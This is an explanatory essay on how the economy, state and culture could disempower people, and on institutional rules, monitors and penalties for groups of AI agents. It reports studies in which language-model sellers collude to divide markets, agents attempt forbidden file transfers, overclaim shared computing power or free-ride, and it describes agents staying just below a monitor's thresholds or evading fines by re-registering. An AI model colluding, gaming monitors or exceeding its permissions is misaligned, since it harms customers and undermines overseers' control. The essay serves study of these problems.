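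Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, the state and culture can influence one another against people's interests as easily as for them, so we can't count on a healthy state to correct the economy or a healthy culture to correct the state. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to shape laws and public attitudes. Companies that profit from replacing workers will have similar reasons to lobby for it, and each success will leave them with more money for the next campaign.

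A remedy in one place can also create a weakness in another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. This solves the immediate problem, but citizens who used to fund the government now depend on it, so it gains power over them as they lose power over it. If the government also protects people from manipulative AI by regulating what they see, it gains control over how they learn about the government. Giving voters more direct power would counter that, but would also make the state more vulnerable to anyone who can sway them.

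This part of the argument shows only that such failures could spread. The same connections have also carried corrections, as when governments eventually restricted tobacco advertising. Kulveit and colleagues expect worse this time because the pressure to replace people would act on all three systems at once, leaving none of them in a good position to correct the others.

### Whether people would keep control

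*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. But a pause would only delay most of the mechanisms that Kulveit and colleagues describe, unless people used the time to change the incentives. The objection is stronger if progress stops before AI can replace most human work, since companies and states would then still need people.

A more common reply is that people will still own the companies. Shareholders don't need jobs to stay rich, and they can dismiss managers who ignore them. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument by Millidge that ownership isn't enough when an economy is growing fast. The English landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. This example supports relative disempowerment better than absolute disempowerment, since a family can lose its influence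 without losing its home. Even if ownership did protect people, it would do so in proportion to what they owned, so someone who lives on wages and has no savings would get no protection.

Voters have a better claim to represent everyone. They could tax AI profits, require human approval of important decisions or forbid AI systems to own property. Kulveit and colleagues favor considering such measures but expect them to serve mainly as stopgaps. Every restriction gives up some of the value AI could create, and the more it gives up, the more companies gain by evading it. A country that restricts AI when others don't may also fall behind, and the strongest economies could end up being those whose citizens have the least power. So voters would probably need international agreements before governments could safely ignore an election.

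The most hopeful objection is that AI will make ordinary people better at defending their interests. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier envisions people coordinating without a central authority in a world where AI is as capable as humans. The idea builds on the economist Ronald Coase, who showed that people can resolve many externalities by making deals, as long as bargaining costs little. Suppose a factory earns $2,000 by running at night, and the noise costs each of 1,000 neighbors $3. Together they could pay the factory $2,500 to stop, which would leave everyone better off, but organizing 1,000 people usually costs more than they would gain. If each neighbor had an AI delegate that could negotiate for pennies, they could make the deal.

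Kulveit and colleagues also recommend AI delegates, provided they represent people faithfully and stay competitive. A delegate can make better use of someone's money, votes and rights, but it can't replace them once they are gone. The factory's neighbors, for example, would still need $2,500 or a legal right to quiet that the factory would have to buy from them. Delegates would therefore help people most while companies and governments still depend on human work, because people could use that bargaining power to secure rights and property that would outlast this dependence.

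## Rules for markets and shared resources used by AI agents

AI delegates that can bargain at very low cost could help a factory's neighbors, but they could also make deals that harm others. For example, two AI agents that sell the same goods, and whose owners asked only for profit, can do exactly what their owners want by agreeing to keep prices high, while their customers overpay. Some researchers therefore propose aligning such groups by changing the rules their members act under rather than what the members want.

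### How two sellers can divide a market

Economists study this problem with the Cournot market, named after Antoine Augustin Cournot, in which sellers choose how much to produce and the price falls as the total rises. Suppose two sellers can each make products A and B. Seller 1 makes A for $40 a unit and B for $50, while seller 2 makes A for $50 and B for $40. If they produce *Q* units of a product between them, its price in dollars is

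*P* = 100 − *Q*/2

Here are three ways a round could go:

| | Price of A | Price of B | Seller 1's profit | Seller 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete in both products | $63.33 | $63.33 | $1,444 | $1,444 |
| Each makes only its cheaper product | $70 | $70 | $1,800 | $1,800 |
| Seller 1 also makes some B | $70 | $60 | $2,000 | $1,200 |

When the sellers compete, each makes 46.7 units of its cheaper product and 26.7 of the other, which is the Nash equilibrium of a single round. When they divide the market, each makes 60 units of its cheaper product and none of the other, so customers get fewer goods at a higher price. Seller 1 could then earn another $200 by also making 20 units of B, but seller 2 would lose $600.

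If the sellers met only once, this temptation would end the division. If they meet round after round, seller 2 can respond by competing in both products from then on. Entering B would then gain seller 1 $200 once and lose it $356 in every later round, so it does better to stay out if each round has more than a 36% chance of leading to another. Each seller only has to learn from past prices and quantities that entering the other's product provokes a response, and needs no instruction to collude or way to send messages.

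A company that owned both sellers would divide production between them in exactly the same way. We can therefore predict the division by treating the pair as one agent that wants the largest joint profit, although neither seller has that goal. But competing in every round is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, so the sellers' goals don't determine whether they will collude, though the rules of the market might.

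### A public rulebook with consequences

Language models do fall into this pattern. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues in which GPT models acted as the two sellers. When each seller had a cost advantage in one product, the models divided the market in all ten runs.

Retraining a seller to serve its owner better wouldn't prevent this, and some researchers expect the problem to grow. *Distributional AGI Safety*, a December 2025 paper by Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, considers the possibility that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a person's, will first appear as a patchwork of specialized agents that trade and delegate work. No single model would then have the general ability, so testing models one at a time could miss it. According to Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues,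 the paper calls for markets that reward safe behavior, permanent identities for agents, records that nobody can alter, and contracts that software can check.

A second paper called *Institutional AI*, by Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), turns this into a more specific proposal. They want every group of agents to operate under a governance graph, a public diagram of the standings an agent can have and the events that move it from one standing to another. In the version for the Cournot market, a seller starts as Active and can move to three worse standings:

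- Warning: everyone can see that the seller is under review, but it pays nothing.
- Fined: the seller loses 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round, depending on its record, and at least $200.
- Suspended: the seller can't produce anything for a fixed period, such as five rounds.

The graph also includes ways back. A seller whose market looks competitive again for two rounds can earn a credit that reduces its fine.

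A public file, the manifest, contains the graph and the rules. Each rule states whom it covers, what they must or must not do, under what conditions, and what happens if they violate it. This format comes from the political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom, who call a statement a norm if it doesn't specify a consequence for violations and a rule if it does. Pierucci and colleagues argue that training and prompts give AI agents only norms. Two programs enforce the manifest's rules without needing access to the agents' reasoning. The Oracle looks for violations in public data such as quantities and market shares, and the Controller applies the penalties listed in the manifest and records each one in a permanent log.

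The penalties have to make collusion unprofitable. If *p* is the probability of a penalty, *S* its expected size and Δπ the extra profit from colluding, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues require

*pS* ≥ Δπ

In the example, Δπ is $356 a round. The lowest fine on a seller earning $1,800 is $630, so competing is more profitable once the chance of a fine in any round exceeds about 56%. But the formula counts the extra profit from only one round. If detection takes the Oracle five rounds, each seller has already made an extra $1,778, which the fines also have to recover.

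Pierucci and colleagues also argue that rules are easier to check than agents, because 100 agents form 4,950 pairs that might behave badly together, while one graph of the rules covers them all. This seems too optimistic, because the gain from colluding depends on which agents are in the market. A fine that outweighs that gain may no longer do so when a third seller or a more capable model joins.

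### Fines against a written prohibition

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested the governance graph on this two-product market. Each seller was a language model told to maximize its long-run profit. It could make up to 100 units a round, saw up to 30 rounds of market history and kept notes, but it couldn't message its rival. The models were GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each paired with a copy of itself and with each of the others. They ran 90 markets under each of three conditions. In the first, the sellers had no rules. In the second, their prompts prohibited collusion, dividing the market and restricting output. In the third, the Oracle and Controller were active, and each round the sellers received a notice of their standing, their penalties and how to recover.

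The researchers measured how far each seller specialized and how concentrated the sales of each product were, relative to the competitive equilibrium. They combined the two measures into a score from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe collusion).

| | No rules | Written prohibition | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
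| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

Enforcement lowered the average score for all six pairings. The written prohibition made little difference overall, and two copies of GPT-5 Mini scored worse with it (3.60) than without it (2.93). The threat of fines alone was rarely enough to make sellers comply. The Controller had to act in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions.

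However, the scale doesn't include prices, so the score can be too high or too low. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues mention that sellers in the 2024 experiment often settled on about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. If the two sellers favor different products in this way, the total for each product is 85 units and the price is $57.50, which is below the competitive price. Customers would benefit from this division, but it counts as severe collusion. If both sellers instead start from the competitive quantities and gradually cut their output of each product by 18%, the price rises to $70 and each seller earns $1,582, but the score is 0 because the proportions stay the same.

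The Oracle monitors the same proportions that the researchers used to judge success, and the notices advised sellers to diversify. The experiment is good evidence that AI sellers will change their product mix when a rule about it has consequences, but much weaker evidence that customers paid less, because some of the 16% fall in profits came from the fines. Sellers with the written prohibition got no feedback on how they were doing, so a condition with the same notices but no fines would help show how much the penalties themselves mattered.

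### When a written rule is enough

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that written prohibitions don't reliably bind agents that are under pressure to optimize. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) reports a case in which a written prohibition did bind an agent. The agent holds a confidential file and has to find a specialist to work on it. Sending the file to another organization earns 10 points, or 9 if the agent first asks for the required approval. Keeping the work in-house earns between 2 and 10 points.

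Without a stated rule, agents sent the file improperly in 46 of 384 runs. A brief written rule reduced this to 27, and a detailed one reduced it to 0. An automatic check that blocked forbidden actions still allowed 22 violations because its record of permissions could become inaccurate. A check with a more reliable record allowed none, although agents attempted violations in 51 runs. In 44 of those runs, the agent finished the task properly after the check stopped it.

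The two studies differ in how much an agent loses by obeying. In the file task, the detailed rule told the agent what to do instead, and the agent lost one point in ten by asking for approval. A seller that gives up a divided market loses a fifth of its profit every round, while it is still prompted to maximize profit. It also has to judge whether making mostly A is market division or just good sense, since it can make A cheaply. A clear rule may therefore need little enforcement if it offers an alternative that sacrifices little, while a rule that demands a large sacrifice probably needs a lot. The file task can't show whether agents keep following written rules when they influence one another, because only one agent in it made decisions.

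### Sharing a lake

Unlike the two sellers, whose cooperation harms others, agents that share a resource more often harm themselves by cooperating too little. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which language-model agents share a fishery, a pasture or the burden of limiting pollution. In the fishery, five agents decide each month how much to catch and then discuss it. The remaining fish double each month, up to a limit of 100 tons. If each agent takes 10 tons a month, the stock recovers fully every time and each agent catches 120 tons in a year. If each tries to take 12, the fish run out in the third month, when each agent has caught only 32 tons.

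*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) summarizes results in which most groups of agents failed to preserve a shared resource. One possible reason is that the agents didn't foresee the collapse. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes a remedy for this in which the agents are told that next month's stock will shrink if everyone takes more than a stated amount.

An agent that understands the lake perfectly may still overfish. Suppose one agent takes an 11th ton. Only 49 tons are left to double, so the lake holds 98 the next month, and the group has to catch 48 tons instead of 50 to restore it. If all five share that cut equally, each loses 0.4 tons. The agent that overfished is still 0.6 tons ahead, while the other four have lost 1.6 between them. A penalty of more than 0.6 tons for each extra ton removes the incentive to overfish if every offender is caught. If only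 half are caught, the penalty has to be more than 1.2 tons.

Better reasoning could make this second problem worse. *Corrupted by Reasoning*, a 2025 paper on games in which agents choose how much to contribute to a common good, reports that reasoning models become free-riders. Its design follows an experiment in which people increasingly moved to groups that could punish free-riders, even if they had at first preferred groups without punishment.

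In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), the agents govern the fishery by voting on rules, which software then carries out. A rule can penalize excessive catches, move resources between agents or expel someone. When fish were plentiful, the share of groups in which all five agents survived was 22.5 percentage points higher with self-government. The advantage disappeared when the lake couldn't feed all five. This makes sense because a catch limit can only prevent waste. Each agent is better off with a limit than with a collapse if there is enough fish for everyone, but if there isn't, a limit that saves the lake leaves somebody without enough to live on.

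The way a rule is presented also matters. In another of Abdullah X's experiments, a few agents treated a cap as a target. Four agents requested shares of 100 units of computing power, with a cap of 30 units each. When their goal was to maximize the group's welfare, agents that needed less than 30 asked for exactly 30 in 2 of 256 cases when the cap was hidden and 16 of 256 when it was visible. Adding an instruction to request only what the task needed reduced this to 0.

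Giving every agent the group's goal could also make the group less efficient. Without a cap, groups of GPT-4.1 Mini agents were almost perfectly efficient when each agent pursued its own task. When each tried to maximize everyone's welfare, efficiency fell to 83%, and in the transcripts some agents requested enough for the whole group. Abdullah X noticed this only after the main analysis and treats it as a hypothesis for a later study.

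*Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a position paper from 2026, argues that problems like these will arise wherever AI agents share tools, data or computing power. It recommends testing models together with the institution they will work in, and varying the resource, the mix of agents and the means of enforcement. It cautions against relying on more punishment alone, because punishment uses up resources and can set off cascades of retaliation. Agents also need to be able to tell what a penalty is for, and the penalty should be legitimate, proportionate and reversible. The market's governance graph has some of these features, such as warnings before fines and credits for recovery, but the sellers could not appeal a fine.

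### Institutions as a source of shared judgment

Appeals matter because no list of rules covers every case. In her talk *Alignment is social*, the economist Gillian Hadfield (2025) bases a different account of alignment on this point. She thinks it is a mistake to extract people's preferences, or a document that summarizes them, and build them into a model. In her account, what people consider acceptable depends on institutions, including informal discussions around a fire as well as courts and legislatures. These institutions let members of a group predict what others will approve of or punish.

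A constitution therefore settles very little on its own. A phrase as vague as "due process" can last for centuries only because courts decide what it means, with procedures for who may speak, what counts as evidence and how nine judges resolve a disagreement. Hadfield wants AI systems to have what she calls normative competence, the ability to work out the rules of an unfamiliar community. A person can do this almost anywhere by watching what people punish and whom they treat as an authority. Her research group is testing whether language-model agents learn a community's rules better when their prompts direct their attention to punishment. It is also studying whether agents need a shared authority to consult, which the researchers call an altar.

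Pierucci and colleagues assume much less about the agents than Hadfield does. They doubt that AI systems have anything like the conscience or concern for reputation that helps people follow rules, so they rely entirely on penalties. Hadfield's agents would be more useful in unforeseen cases, because they could ask what the community would accept, and they could also help enforce its rules. But the two sellers also enforce a norm, since each punishes the other for entering its market. A newcomer that learned right and wrong from what its neighbors punish would learn to respect that division. Normative competence therefore helps customers only if the agent takes its norms from the competition authority rather than from the other sellers.

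### Proving that a hierarchy keeps to its rules

If rules are precise enough, it is possible to prove what follows from them. In *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, Gopinath (2026) proves that a hierarchy meets its overall specification under certain conditions. If a company with a monthly budget of $100,000 lets two departments spend up to $60,000 each, both can keep to their limits while the company overspends by $20,000. Gopinath adds a connecting component above the departments, which propose their next steps to it. It allows a joint step only if both departments agree and the combination is within the company's limits. A department can take some steps alone, with permission from above.

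The two departments and their connecting component then count as one part of a larger hierarchy, so the same construction works at every level. The theorem is that if every basic part meets its specification and every connecting component enforces its own, the whole hierarchy meets the top-level specification. Gopinath checked the main results in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof. The construction is scale-free, as Kulveit wants a theory of agency to be, but its parts have conditions to satisfy instead of goals.

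The theorem is compatible with the claim that aligned parts don't guarantee an aligned whole. An aligned organization needs both well-behaved departments and the connecting component, which the consultancy of AI agents lacked.

Before the proof applies, people must specify where the system ends, what its surroundings might do and which behavior the system is permitted. They must also list what it has to be able to do, because a system that refuses every task never breaks a rule. The theorem covers only the limits on behavior, so designers have to show separately that the system can do its job and that the running software matches the mathematical model. Gopinath leaves the choice of legitimate limits to people and their institutions. In the Cournot market, somebody would have to define competition. If the definition covered only the sellers' proportions, designers could prove that the market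 met it despite the 18% cut in output.

### False names, captured rules and the people who write them

Agents will look for such gaps. For example, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues expect agents to stay just below the Oracle's thresholds. The researchers suggest attacking the rules to find weaknesses, then publishing each revision. This would help with gaps that the testers think of, but a capable seller may find others.

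Penalties also depend on agents being unable to escape their records. If the owner of a fined seller can close it and open an identical one under a new name, a $630 fine deters the owner only if the new name costs more than $630. The permanent identities in *Distributional AGI Safety* are one way to address this. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo*, which draws on a 2026 workshop, also calls for standard IDs for agents and registries of models. Regulators could also require every new seller to pay a deposit larger than the fines it might try to avoid. These measures don't settle how to divide the blame when several identified agents cause a harm that none of them could have caused alone.

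The people who write the rules may have the wrong aims themselves. A company that profits from collusion has good reason to lobby for a lower fine or a slower Oracle, just as tobacco companies worked to shape the laws that governed them. Publishing the manifest makes such changes visible, but outsiders still need the power to reverse them.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* argues that aligning a collective only moves the problem to the collective's interactions with people, institutions and changing incentives. If those institutions include the rule-makers, the rule-makers' aims need aligning too. Choosing the principles through a fair process doesn't help much, since people would then have to agree on which process is fair. The paper recommends treating safety as continuing work, in which developers and institutions monitor how deployed AI agents affect society and respond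 together to problems such as agents swamping a public system with submissions. Whoever deploys agents or gives them resources would remain identifiable and accountable.

Supporters of institutional design accept much of this. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) holds that people must keep legitimate authority over a collective's objectives, its priorities and the risks it may take. On a poster for the position paper, Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues write that humans should have a say in the values of AI institutions for as long as humans bear the consequences, even if AI systems eventually design and run those institutions. Neither the paper nor the poster explains how people should settle their disagreements about objectives, so people trying to write the rules again face the problems of social choice theory.

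There is still a case for not relying on the agents alone. The Cosmos Institute's blog post *of swarms and sand gods* compares trusting one model's good character to living under a supposedly benevolent king, and adds that well-designed institutions don't remove the need for aligned models. People can also read a rulebook, but they can't read a model's weights. A consumer group could object that a 35% fine is too low, or that the Oracle should monitor prices as well as proportions. But the sellers can read the same thresholds and find any gap that the public can.
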